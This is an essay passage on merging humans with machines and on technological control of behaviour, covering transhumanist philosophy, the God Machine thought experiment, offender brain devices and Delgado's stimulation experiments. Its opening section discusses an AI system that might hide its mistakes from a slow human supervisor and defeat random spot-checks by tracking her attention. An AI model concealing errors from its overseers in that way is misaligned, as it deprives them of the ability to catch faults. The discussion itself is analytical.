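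Supervision is harder when an AI system works much faster than the person supervising it. Suppose Ines works with an AI system that proposes 1,000 corrections to her ledgers every hour, and she can examine 20 of them with care. If an implant lets her approve a correction just by thinking of it, she can approve all 1,000, but she still understands only 20. The other 980 are approved in her name without her having judged whether they are right.

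She could do better by choosing her 20 at random. If one correction in ten is bad, she has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one in an hour. If one in a hundred is bad, the chance is about 18 per cent. So a slow supervisor can notice common faults but will often miss rare ones. The check also depends on choosing corrections that the system can't predict. If the system had a reason to hide its mistakes, an implant that showed it where her attention was going could defeat the check.

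This is a problem for the whole argument. If an AI system reliably does what people want, they can direct it with a keyboard, though perhaps a little slowly. If it pursues other goals, connecting it to people's brains doesn't change those goals, and it gives the system new information and perhaps new ways to intervene. A defender could reply that real systems will fall between these extremes. A fast link might let Ines correct misunderstandings sooner or convey what she wants in more detail than she could type. That would be useful, but much less so than staying in charge of a system 600 times faster than she is.

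Another reply, closer to Kurzweil's view, is that the person and the machine are a single partner. According to the extended mind thesis, which some philosophers hold, a person's mind can include external objects. Erler and Müller report three conditions for this from Andy Clark, one of the thesis's originators. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must more or less automatically endorse what it provides, and the information must be easily accessible. If Ines's assistant meets these conditions, its decisions are in a sense hers too.

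But automatic endorsement also turns advice into control, and calling the assistant part of her mind doesn't change this, since a company can still send updates to that part. Erler and Müller themselves note that the thesis is controversial, and prefer to say that users can override advice, or follow it only after considering the reasons for it.

They also defend much ordinary delegation. Their example is Theodore, who wants his retirement savings to do well but does not want to learn about investing. He can rationally leave most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and accept that his own skills will remain undeveloped. Theodore keeps his autonomy because he chose which decisions to hand over and could take them back. A merged person who could no longer think without the machine would not have that option.

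### Human nature and self-authorship

Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist, argues that transhumanism threatens equality. He says equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence that makes differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence unimportant. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, and he thinks that if they succeed, people will lose their reason to treat one another as equals.

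Fukuyama's objection mainly concerns what people owe one another. It bears on control because people who lose equal standing may also lose protection from their rulers. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he also discusses the control of behaviour directly. He worries that Prozac and Ritalin, though prescribed for real illnesses, also push people towards a socially convenient personality. No machine is involved, and patients or their parents often ask for the drugs. His example resembles Williamson's story, in which the humanoids treat unhappiness as a medical problem.

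Levy's view that people have always been cyborgs is one answer to Fukuyama. If the human essence has survived writing and spectacles, it may also survive an implant. Fukuyama could reply that spectacles don't change anyone's motives. People also disagree about what the human essence is, so it is hard to tell when a device has altered it.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises a more specific concern about parents who choose their children's genes. A child normally grows up able to see herself as the author of her own life. Her parents influence her through upbringing, but she can argue with them and later reject what they taught her, which she can't do with a genetic programme they chose before she was born. Habermas fears that a child whose genes were chosen may find it harder to see her life as her own, and that she and her parents can never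 be equals in this respect, because they designed her.

An adult who chooses an implant is better off than this child in that she consents, and surgeons may be able to remove the device. But she is worse off in another way, because someone else could keep changing a networked implant after it was fitted. In Dennett's terms, a company that can reprogram an implant is piloting a drone, whereas parents who choose genes throw a stone that they can't steer afterwards. Habermas's argument was about the second case, in which someone else has already finished the design.

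He would therefore worry most about someone who received an adjustable implant as a child and could not live without it as an adult, and least about someone who could read the device's settings, change them and switch it off.

### Would the same person survive?

The merger argument assumes that someone who merges with a machine remains the same person. The philosopher Susan Schneider questions this in *Artificial You* (2019). Kurzweil and many other transhumanists think that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in a different material. Schneider points out that radical enhancement changes the pattern as well as the material. If a device replaces someone's memories and ways of reasoning with much better ones, then on the transhumanists' own view the improved being may be somebody else.

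A further problem is that if one computer could run a person's pattern, two could run it at once. The copies would soon have different experiences, so they could not both be the original, and we could not tell from the pattern which one was. Schneider also argues that nobody yet knows whether an artificial replacement for part of the brain would support consciousness, so someone who replaced enough of their brain might leave behind a system that talked like them but felt nothing.

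Defenders can point out that people already survive gradual change. Their bodies replace much of their material over the years, and they learn and forget, yet we don't say that they have died. If each step in a merger were as small as a year of ordinary life, it would be hard to say at which step the person disappeared. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single implant would be fatal. It works less well for a merger that ends, as Kurzweil predicts, with the biological part making up a tiny fraction of the whole, because many small steps can still lead to something completely different.

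The size of the merger therefore matters a great deal for control. A small link leaves the brain intact, so the person survives, but the example of the contract suggests that they may still be unable to keep up. Someone with a very large link might keep up, but might no longer be the person who wanted to stay in control. Advocates need a merger large enough for people to keep up and small enough for them to survive, and they haven't shown that one exists.

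### Competition and regulation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, is sympathetic to enhancement. In "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), he writes that the desire to acquire new capacities is as old as the human species. But in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he warns that competition could eliminate much of what makes life worth living, even if every technology worked as intended.

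In one of his scenarios, people can connect their minds to specialised programs. Someone who is bad at arithmetic rents a module to do it. Modules then become available for language, planning and eventually choosing goals. Renting each one is sensible because it does the job better than the person can, and people who insist on doing their own thinking lose work to those who use modules. But the modules may have no conscious experience, so if people hand over everything to them, the economy could flourish while nobody enjoyed it.

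In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) treats an inability to become "mindless outsourcers" as one of the limits on technology that would help human nature survive, and he doubts that such limits will hold. He also compares AI to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of genetic material that a biologist grew in a laboratory. They evolved to copy themselves faster by losing whatever they did not need for copying. Sotala thinks that AI systems that did not have to respect human life and property might likewise defeat those that protected people.

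Competition drives both Bostrom's scenario and the argument of Butler's Erewhonian professor, but the people in the professor's argument keep their minds. By the definition in the first section, nobody controls the people in Bostrom's scenario, although they have lost control of their future. In arguing for merging, Musk recommends the same first step of connecting to something more capable to stay competitive.

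The scenario depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Outsourcing may remain slightly less efficient than doing some things oneself, customers may pay more for work by conscious people, or the modules may turn out to be conscious. Bostrom presented the scenario as a possibility to guard against and gave no probability. He thought that avoiding it might require a "singleton", one decision-making body at the highest level that could prevent harmful competition. This body could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, so his remedy would concentrate a great deal of power.

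James Hughes, an American sociologist and transhumanist, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that people have a right to change their bodies and minds, and that democratic governments should make sure the technologies are safe and available to everyone. He disagrees with both libertarian transhumanists, who would leave more to the market, and people who want to ban these technologies.

Regulation of this kind could deal with several of the dangers in the fiction. A law could require every implant to have an off switch, or forbid a company like Rivermind to make its customers speak advertisements. Equal access would also reduce the danger that a merged minority would rule everyone else. It would do less to reduce dependence on a supplier, because one company could have power over the whole population if the government gave everyone the same implant. Democratic regulation also relies on citizens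 who can judge the government independently, and a government that could adjust their brains would be able to interfere with that judgement.

### The Russian debate

Russian philosophers have debated many of the same questions, often in different terms. Gubanov and Cheremnykh (2023), in *Our Future: Neohuman or Posthuman?*, divide transhumanists into moderates and radicals. Moderates want to produce a "neohuman", who keeps the human essence even in an altered or artificial body. Radicals accept a "posthuman" with a different essence, in effect a new species of intelligent being. Gubanov and Cheremnykh side with the moderates, who they say include David Dubrovsky and Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045, a movement that wants to move human minds into artificial bodies. They class Bostrom as a radical.

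The division depends on their distinction between essence and nature. A person's essence is psychological and social, and includes thoughts, motives, will and self-awareness. A person's nature is that essence together with whatever physically carries it. Itskov would replace the whole body, but he counts as moderate because he expects the mind to stay the same. To support the idea that a mind could move, they cite Dubrovsky's principle that different materials can perform the same functions. Schneider's objection also applies, since a machine that performed all of a person's functions might be a copy of that person.

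In *Possible Risks of Transhumanist Transformations of Human Nature* (2023), Cheremnykh and Gubanov examine five main risks. They deal with each as follows:

| Risk | Their response |
| --- | --- |
| Violence between ordinary people and posthumans | An ordinary social problem, which laws and institutions exist to prevent |
| Loss of cultural and psychological diversity | Imaginary, because richer intellects would differ more from one another |
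| Loss of creativity once people reach an upper limit | Imaginary, because improvement could continue indefinitely |
| Abandonment of humanist principles | Applies only to radical transhumanism |
| Unintended harm from scientific work | Real, and a reason for temporary bans on the most dangerous experiments |

The list does not include machines controlling people's behaviour. The closest item is a passage on violence, which quotes the American lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi. They fear that posthumans, who are altered people rather than machines, might see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter. When Cheremnykh and Gubanov mention a loss of control, they mean that scientists may lose control of an experiment.

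The omission is surprising because, by their own account, control would be among the most serious risks. They say that humans are the only beings on Earth capable of self-determination, meaning the ability to direct and improve their own lives. A machine that took away this ability would damage the essence that moderates promise to preserve, even if it left the body untouched.

Another of their papers, *The Concept of the Posthuman in Contemporary Philosophical Discourse* (Cheremnykh and Gubanov, 2023), suggests a reason for the gap. It reports that Bostrom expects posthumans to have great self-discipline and to avoid outside influence, and that the transhumanist philosopher Max More expects people who govern themselves well to lose the desire to control others, so that society would not need external government. People who expect enhancement to make us more independent are unlikely to ask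 whether it could make us easier to direct. But these predictions describe enhancement that has succeeded, and they give no reassurance about a device that someone else owns.

Gubanov and Cheremnykh (2025), in *An Analysis of Some Critical Assessments of Transhumanism*, defend human modification partly as a way to save civilisation. They blame its crisis on greed, aggression and selfishness, which they think are partly genetic and which they say religion and education have failed to remove. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have made a similar case for moral enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to make people behave better. Gubanov and Cheremnykh also distinguish three attitudes to risk. Bioconservatives would avoid it, radicals would go ahead regardless, and moderates would accept reasonable risks and look for ways to reduce them. They call Bostrom a radical, but he doesn't fit that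 description because he wrote at length about how enhancement could go wrong.

The transhumanists' most persistent opponent is the philosopher Vladimir Kutyrev, who regards transhumanism as the negation of humanism. He reportedly believes that the lives of modified people would shrink to a "primitive form of abiotic intellect". They would have no fears or joys, set no goals, and relate differently to themselves. The principle that we should treat a person as an end, and never only as a means, would stop working.

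Of these predictions, the loss of goals is the most relevant to control, because someone with no goals would have no reason to resist instructions, much like D-503 after his operation. Gubanov and Cheremnykh reply that Kutyrev's criticism applies only to radicals, and that a neohuman would keep love, justice and creativity. Neither side explains what in the technology would destroy or preserve these things, so they disagree largely about what they expect modified people to be like.

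In *Post-humanism*, the historian and philosopher Andrei Medushevsky (2024) asks whether posthumanism is a scientific theory, a social utopia or a new ideology of domination. He uses the word for a broad family of ideas, including technological transhumanism, that deny humans a special place in the world. He finds its scientific arguments interesting but says they come with a political programme. Posthumanists promise to abolish hierarchies of sex, race and species, but in his view they would replace them with new ones between those who make the technology and those who use it, and between enhanced people and ordinary ones.

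Medushevsky therefore asks who would become the engineers of human bodies and souls, an echo of Stalin's description of writers. He expects programmers to become a new class of social designers. He also writes that people with implanted chips would own the technology and depend on it more and more, but would lose control over its use. Violet in *Feed* is in a similar position, because she has the implant in her head but can't get the company to repair it.

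Medushevsky goes too far when he suggests that posthumanism could produce a power more despotic than any before it because biotechnology can, at least in theory, program consciousness. He does not explain how this would work. He is more careful about popular fears of chips, which grew during the Covid-19 vaccination campaigns. Opponents saw chips as a way for transnational elites to control everyone. Medushevsky complains that these opponents offered no alternative and ignored the benefits for communication. He himself suggests either refusing the chips or allowing them only under laws that prevent any single political centre from dominating. Such laws would rule out many versions of Bostrom's singleton, perhaps including the democratic one.

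## Would it be acceptable for a machine to stop people doing wrong?

Most of the novelists and philosophers discussed so far have treated control by machines as a danger, but a few authors have recommended it as a way to prevent crime. They want machines to stop people from doing certain things and otherwise leave them alone.

### A burglar goes shopping

In 1972, Barton Ingraham and Gerald Smith proposed that the authorities monitor parolees electronically 24 hours a day and step in to control some of their behaviour. Heath (1974) attacked the idea in *Genocide of the Mind* but quoted their main example. A parolee with a record of burglary goes to a downtown shopping district. Sensors show his location, faster breathing, tense muscles and rising adrenaline. Ingraham and Smith thought it a safe guess that he was "up to no good". A computer would weigh the probabilities and alert the police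 or his parole officer. If he had a suitable implant, it could instead send an electrical signal that made him forget or abandon his plan.

No implant could do that in 1972, but even if one could, the difference between an alert and a signal would matter. A police officer who responds to an alert may find the man buying shoes, and can apologise. The signal acts on the computer's guess before anyone has checked it. Suppose the man visits the district 300 times a year and means to burgle a shop on three of those visits. A computer that caught all three, and was wrong about only 5 per cent of the others, would still raise about 15 false alarms a year. With alerts, he would have 15 tiresome conversations, whereas with the implant he would lose 15 innocent plans and might not remember having made them.

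Smith called electronic control the cheapest and most effective remedy for an expensive penal system that seldom changed anyone. According to Heath, Smith saw "tremendous humanitarian value" in it, although he gave the individual offender the lowest priority. R. K. Schwitzgebel, who had already tested tracking devices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was more worried about abuse. In *Issues in the Use of an Electronic Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists* (1969), he imagined that prisons might someday become museums, but warned that misuse could seriously harm the civil liberties of offenders and everyone else. A critic, Professor Beck, asked what confidence anyone could have that the authorities would apply the system humanely, and Schwitzgebel answered "None" in his *Reply to Professor Beck's Commentary*.

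Courts later adopted the tracking but not the implants. IEEE Spectrum describes a man, Jeffrey, who had to wear two ankle monitors, one for the county and one for the state. The county's monitor reported a violation, but the state's did not. Parole officers had him arrested, but the district attorney dismissed the charge because the monitors' reports conflicted, and the vendor later admitted a system error. If an implant had stopped Jeffrey from doing something, there would have been no charge to dismiss. The article's author experimented with such monitors in the 1960s and now considers their widespread use misguided.

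### Consent in detention

Heath expected that prisoners would have to "consent" to these devices to get out. Judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court considered a similar bargain in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973). In 1955 another Michigan court had committed a man, whom the judges call John Doe, to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He was charged with murdering and raping a student nurse but never stood trial.

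Seventeen years later, two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, planned to compare two treatments for uncontrollable aggression. One was surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and the other was a drug that acts on male hormones. They wanted 24 patients, but found only Doe suitable for the surgery. Doe and his parents signed consent forms, and two review committees approved. A lawyer named Kaimowitz then told the *Detroit Free Press* about the project, and the publicity ended it.

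The judges ruled anyway, because someone could have revived the experiment. They held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that a detained patient could not reliably meet these conditions for experimental brain surgery. Doe had lived for years in places where other people made his decisions, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask him what he wanted. Nobody knew enough about the surgery to inform him properly, since it could increase rage as well as calm it. The hospital also controlled almost everything he cared about, from a lamp in his room to a picnic with his family. His release might depend on his cooperation, and he had agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative.

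Counsel for Rodin and Gottlieb argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to consent to almost anything. If that invalidated Doe's consent, it would invalidate nearly everybody's. The judges avoided this result by making the standard for consent depend on the procedure. They accepted that a detained patient could consent to established brain surgery, but they set a stricter standard for surgery that was experimental, dangerous and irreversible. They also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In their view, a right to express ideas means little without a right to generate them, and the proposed surgery could damage a person's ability to generate ideas.

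A safe, removable device would answer several of these objections, because doctors could explain its effects and undo them. The patient would still depend on the hospital for his release.

### Improving everyone

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are concerned with the whole population. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that people now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent it. They therefore want scientists to look for drugs or other biological means of moral enhancement.

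Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, thought the early science was promising, though the experiments they describe had mixed results. In one, volunteers who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted a partner with more money, but later researchers have had trouble repeating this. In another experiment, volunteers on oxytocin became more willing to sacrifice a person of another race than one of their own to save a group. An antidepressant that acts on serotonin made people share money more fairly. But people with reduced serotonin rejected unfair offers more often, which suggests that raising serotonin might make people easier to exploit. A government that gave everyone such a drug might make citizens kinder but also less likely to object to unfair treatment.

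Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, adds that alcohol can give someone the courage to do the right thing without making them a better person, since it can just as easily give them the courage to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu agree that judgement needs to guide sympathy. They say that a genuine enhancement would make people respond more strongly to real reasons for sympathy, such as someone else's suffering. None of the drugs in these experiments clearly has that effect.

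### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe the God Machine, a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It doesn't depend on drugs or on improving anyone. It acts only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide to commit such an act, or has just decided to, the Machine changes their mind or makes them forget the whole thing. It ignores petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu consider interference bad in itself and think it is justified only when it prevents something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the Machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They invented it to test whether people have good reasons for disliking such control.

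Their defence borrows from Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher who published a famous example in 1969. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is able to make him do it. Black waits to see what Jones will decide. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wanted, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds him responsible, because Black played no part in what he did. Persson and Savulescu replace Black with a "freaky mechanism" in a person's brain, which would force a right decision if a wrong one were forming. If the person decides rightly unaided, they think the person deserves the usual praise. Applied to the God Machine, the argument runs as follows:

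1. Whether people act freely depends on what actually leads to their acts, and not on what would have happened if they had started to choose differently.
2. The Machine does nothing to people who never start to choose a grave wrong.
3. Their choices therefore come about just as they would have without it.
4. So these people act as freely as they would have without it.

This is a good argument about acting freely, but people also lose freedom when they lose options. John Harris, a British bioethicist and the Machine's main critic, compares its subjects to someone in a room who doesn't know the door is locked. That person isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who wants to stay in the room stays there freely. Both claims can be true. A woman who would never have considered murder acts as freely under the Machine as before, but she has one fewer option. Persson and Savulescu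 accept that nobody under the Machine would be free to commit murder, so it would be too strong to say that she loses no freedom.

The third premise is also doubtful. Jones does not know about Black, but people would presumably know about the God Machine, and some might behave well only because they thought behaving badly was impossible. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* makes the related point that people could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from grave wrongs. Since the Machine leaves no trace, a man who had never hurt anyone could not tell whether he was gentle or the Machine had repeatedly corrected him.

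Black can also stay out of Jones's life, whereas the Machine has to read everyone's mind continuously to detect when to intervene. Persson and Savulescu reply that an all-knowing God would do the same, that believers don't complain of it, and that perhaps we should reject a right to privacy. But believers think that God is perfectly good and never malfunctions, and nobody can assume either of a computer. Persson and Savulescu respond that a God who permits the torture of children may not be so trustworthy, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to trust the Machine.

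### The freedom to fall

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objected to moral enhancement before the God Machine appeared. He quotes God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks autonomy requires this freedom, since a person who can't do wrong does not choose to do right. He does not object to making people better through upbringing and education, or by improving their thinking in general. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it leaves people unable to choose to try to be good. In *How to Be Good* (2016), he says the Machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes, and likens life under it to slavery.

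*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* says that the "freedom to fall" could mean either freedom of action or freedom of choice. A machine that only held a man's arm would leave him free to choose to strike, and his motives might be as bad as ever. The God Machine acts on the choice itself. Persson and Savulescu say that even this isn't moral enhancement in their sense, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right.

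Persson and Savulescu answer Harris by pointing out how much freedom would remain. People could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and whatever someone might learn by torturing a child is not worth the child's suffering. They also compare the Machine with law. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their argument that we are not free to commit serious crimes now, since the law forbids them, and that the absence of victims would outweigh any further loss of freedom. Persson and Savulescu admit that the comparison is imperfect, because people can break a law if they accept the risk of punishment, whereas the Machine would remove their ability to commit the crime.

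This argument is persuasive as a defence of preventing murder, because people would still have plenty of chances to be good or bad. But the ability to break a law also protects people when the law is wrong. In the United States in the 1850s, people who helped slaves to escape were breaking federal law. A machine that enforced the official view of serious wrongdoing then might have stopped them, and without escapes, people would have had fewer occasions to see that the law was unjust. Persson and Savulescu would avoid this by keeping the list of forbidden acts very short, so their safeguard depends heavily on who controls the list.

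Harris asks how anyone could regulate or challenge the Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing innocent people who don't consent, would be on a permanent black list, and others on a permanent white list. If members were about to move an act off either list, the Machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by recalling Hitler's rise to power in 1933. But the Machine would then be changing the minds of legislators who were voting, not committing murder, torture or rape, and it would be doing so for the benefit of whoever drew up the original lists.

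Sparrow argues that the God Machine would make people unfree even if it never acted. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master could thwart any of the slave's plans but chooses not to. We still don't think the slave is free. Under Dennett's definition too, someone can have control without using it. The God Machine can alter any mental state, and only its rule limits it to preventing grave wrongs, so anyone able to change the rule could control everybody.

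A defender could reply that an army has the power to enslave its own country, yet its citizens are not slaves. But generals know that soldiers can refuse orders, whereas the God Machine needs no soldiers and could change the mind of anyone who thought of switching it off. Sparrow also asks why people too immoral to manage their existing technology should be trusted with this one, when a government would find it easier to make citizens docile than good.

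### Devices for offenders

*Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* (Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2021) discusses a device closer to existing technology. Closed-loop devices can interrupt epileptic seizures, and in theory a similar device could respond to signs of aggression or sexual arousal in a convicted offender. Some courts already use drugs to suppress offenders' sexual desire. The drugs work around the clock and have side effects, whereas a device would act only when it detected arousal, so an offender might reasonably prefer it.

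The effect on an offender's autonomy depends partly on what autonomy means. If it means freedom from interference, a device that acts for the state reduces it. If it means control over one's own life, the device could increase it for a man who regrets the urges that keep ruining his rehabilitation. A man who sees nothing wrong with his urges would not benefit in this way. The effect also depends on whether the device acts automatically or warns the wearer and leaves the decision to him. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that an offender might start with little say and gain more as he made progress.

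European human rights law gives him uncertain protection. The right to freedom of thought is absolute, but the European Court of Human Rights applies it only to views that are somewhat serious and coherent, and a sexual urge may not qualify. Freedom of expression is broader, but brain signals may not count as expression. The right to respect for private life clearly applies, but states may limit it to prevent crime. For this reason, some scholars want new rights to protect the mind.

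Ligthart and colleagues also ask who would be to blame if a device failed. They imagine a man with a conviction for child abuse whose device suppresses his arousal for four years. One day it fails to detect his arousal and he touches a child. If the failure only returned him to his earlier level of self-control, and he was responsible for his actions then, he seems responsible now. But he has some excuse, because he had come to rely on the device and without warning could no longer predict how his mind would behave. He would have a stronger excuse if the device had malfunctioned and caused the urge. If the device also learned from experience, its makers might not have foreseen the failure, and criminal liability usually requires foresight or negligence. The state could then have used a device to take over part of a man's self-control, with no one answerable for what the device did.

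An offender might have the formal right to refuse such a device, but accept it because he was desperate to avoid more time in prison. Even if nobody linked the device to early release, he might know that accepting it would make him look less dangerous to a parole board.

Desperation alone doesn't invalidate consent. People with cancer agree to dangerous operations because they are afraid of dying, and we don't accuse the surgeon of coercion. But the surgeon didn't cause the cancer, whereas the state controls both the offer and what happens to a prisoner who refuses it. If his sentence is fair and refusing won't change it, the device gives him an extra choice, and he can accept it freely. If officials hold a refusal against him, or judges pass longer sentences because they expect offenders to take the device, the offer works like a threat, because refusing leaves him worse off than if there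 had been no offer. Doe's position was even worse, because the Wayne County Circuit Court had ruled in March 1973 that his detention was unconstitutional, so the state already owed him the release he hoped to earn by cooperating.

### One assault

Suppose Marek has been to prison twice for attacking strangers, and now has a device that responds to the brain activity that comes before his attacks. One night he raises a bottle to hit a man who has scratched his car. The device stimulates his brain, his anger fades, and he lowers his arm, so the man goes home unhurt.

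If Marek asked for the device, chose its rule and can switch it off at any moment, nobody else controls him. But the device would then do little to protect the man in the car park, because Marek is most likely to switch it off when he is furious. He might choose a switch that takes 24 hours to work, so that he could still change his mind, but not in a temper. Ulysses similarly had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Sparrow sees such arrangements as the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, but accepts them within limits.

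Suppose that a court wrote the same rule and Marek has no switch. The other man is just as safe, but it still matters to Marek who wrote the rule. The following year, the court could decide that the device should also stop him from shouting at police officers or joining a strike, and he could not refuse, however well he had behaved in the meantime.

The court could instead give him a switch that turns the device off immediately, and return him to prison if he used it. Marek would then face an ordinary threat, which he could defy if he had a good enough reason. He might have one if the man in the car park had attacked him first. The device detects fury but can't tell who is at fault, so it would stop Marek even when he was defending himself. With the switch, he could fight back and explain himself to a judge later. But he could also use it to attack someone. The 24-hour delay protects strangers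 from that, but would leave him helpless if he were attacked. Unless the device can tell the two situations apart, someone has to bear the risk of its mistakes. It is easier to justify placing that risk on Marek if he chose it.

The manufacturer could also change the rule in a software update after Marek had agreed to it. Lavazza argues that brain devices should detect and stop any change the wearer has not authorised. This would protect Marek from the manufacturer and from a court that wanted to add triggers. The court could still offer him the device, but it would have to ask him again before extending the rule to strikes.

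## What can brain stimulation make a person do?

Marek's imaginary device made his anger fade without changing anything else about him. Physiologists have been looking for effects that precise since 1870, when Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig electrically stimulated the brains of dogs. They concluded that particular mental functions, probably all of them, depend on particular places in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* describes how their work led to the maps of movement that Charles Sherrington, Wilder Penfield and others later drew. If every function had its own place, someone who put electrodes in enough of those places could make a person do nearly anything.

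### Delgado's animals

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, did more than anyone to spread that idea. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, Delgado (1969) described the "stimoceiver", a small radio device that could stimulate three points in the brain and send back recordings from three channels while the animal or patient moved freely. He thought it might soon provide a link "from man to computer to man".

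In 1963 or 1964 (accounts differ), Delgado stimulated the brains of fighting bulls by radio at a ranch in Córdoba. He never published a scientific paper about the bulls. The fullest account is a chapter he wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado´s Radio Controlled Bulls* (Marzullo, 2017) translates and discusses it. Delgado inserted bundles of fine steel wires to reach the motor cortex, the caudate nucleus (which helps to plan movement) and the thalamus (which relays signals between other parts of the brain). He stimulated the left caudate of a bull named Cayetano at 100 pulses a second and raised the current in steps. At 0.1 milliamps nothing happened. At 0.5 Cayetano turned his head to the left and held it there, at 0.7 he turned in a complete circle, and at 0.9 he circled faster. Stimulation on the right side made him circle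 to the right.

The famous photographs show another bull, Lucero. Delgado stood in the ring with a cape in one hand and the transmitter in the other, and switched on the current when the charging bull was two or three metres away. Lucero stopped and stood still, blinking and breathing regularly. Once Delgado was behind a barrier, he switched off the current, and Lucero charged the barrier. On one occasion the transmission failed and the bull reached Delgado, who escaped with only a fright.

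Delgado believed he had switched off Lucero's aggression, but the psychologist Elliot Valenstein disagreed in *Brain Control* (1973). According to *Neurorights in History* (Schleim, 2021), Valenstein thought the stimulation had probably interrupted movement in general. Delgado's own account supports Valenstein, since the same kind of stimulation made eating bulls stop chewing and walking bulls stop walking. When Delgado tried to make docile bulls aggressive by stimulating the thalamus, he produced movements but no aggression. The best evidence for Delgado's view is that after repeated stimulation the bulls let people stand in the ring for several minutes without attacking, but a tired or bewildered bull might do the same.

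Marzullo compares Lucero to someone who starts to throw a punch when a pulse to the brain stops his arm, but who may be as angry as ever. Heart rate or blood pressure might have helped to show whether Lucero was still angry, though they would have been hard to measure in a charging bull. Delgado did not score the animals' behaviour, and he does not appear to have examined their brains to see where the wires were. He said that the effect varied from bull to bull. He could stop Lucero or turn Cayetano in either direction, which is control in Dennett's sense, but over a very small set of actions.

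Delgado changed how a whole group of monkeys behaved by stimulating the dominant male's caudate nucleus for five seconds a minute over an hour. The other monkeys began to move freely around the cage without showing him their usual respect. *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005) describes a version in which Delgado put a lever in the cage that triggered the stimulation, and a female learned to pull it whenever the male threatened her. Delgado wrote that an individual had overpowered a dictator by remote control. But if the stimulation kept interrupting the male, he would be less frightening whether or not he felt calmer, so the experiment has the same weakness as the one with the bull.

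Delgado thought his experiment on Paddy, a female chimpanzee, deserved more attention. The equipment detected spindles, which are short bursts of rhythmic activity, in her amygdala. Each time, it stimulated the central grey, a region of the midbrain, which gave her a painful or unpleasant sensation. Horgan reports that after two hours Paddy's amygdala was producing 50 per cent fewer spindles, and within six days 99 per cent fewer. She also became "quieter, less attentive and less motivated" in behavioural tests. Lorusso, Mohan and Jacobs (2022), in *Jose Delgado*, regard the experiment as a major step towards closed-loop stimulation, though they add that the process was not systematic at the time. We can't tell from one chimpanzee whether losing the spindles or six days of unpleasant pulses changed her behaviour.

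Paddy's brain learned to suppress a rhythm that brought an unpleasant pulse, much as Benson's brain in *The Terminal Man* learns to seek a pleasant one. Crichton, who had studied under one of Delgado's collaborators, was therefore right that a brain can learn from stimulation that depends on its own activity, but Delgado had not taught Paddy to do anything in particular.

### Guided rats

Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, produced much more complicated behaviour than Delgado had, without directly moving the animals' limbs. They placed electrodes in the brain areas that receive signals from each rat's left and right whiskers, and another in the medial forebrain bundle, where stimulation is rewarding. A pulse to one whisker area served as a cue, like a touch on that side of the face. If the rat turned that way, it received a rewarding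 pulse. After training, an operator with a laptop could guide five rats from up to 500 metres away. The rats climbed, jumped, crossed ledges, explored piles of rubble and entered brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

The operator chose the route, and the rat worked out how to place its feet. This is why the method achieved so much with so few electrodes, and why it depended on the rat having learned the cues and wanting the reward. Other researchers have used stimulation to produce movements in animals more directly. *Current Stimulation of the Midbrain Nucleus in Pigeons for Avian Flight Control* mentions work in which midbrain stimulation made pigeons step forward, take off or turn their bodies.

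Pugh and colleagues raised the possibility that an attacker could train a patient with pleasant stimulation, and the rat experiments are the closest evidence for it. But turning left is easy to reward, because the rat can do it at once and the operator can see it happen. An employer who wanted Ines to stay in her job would have to reward thoughts that take weeks to form and that nobody else can see. She could also notice that she felt unusually cheerful whenever she read company news, and see a doctor.

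### Movements and memories

Surgeons can ask human patients what stimulation feels like. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, under local anaesthetic. Before he removed any tissue, he touched the surface of the brain with an electrode to find the areas he needed to spare. Stimulating the strip of cortex that controls movement made a finger bend or a foot twitch. Stimulating the area just behind it caused tingling in a particular part of the body. Stimulation could also make patients cry out with a long vowel sound, but it didn't produce words.

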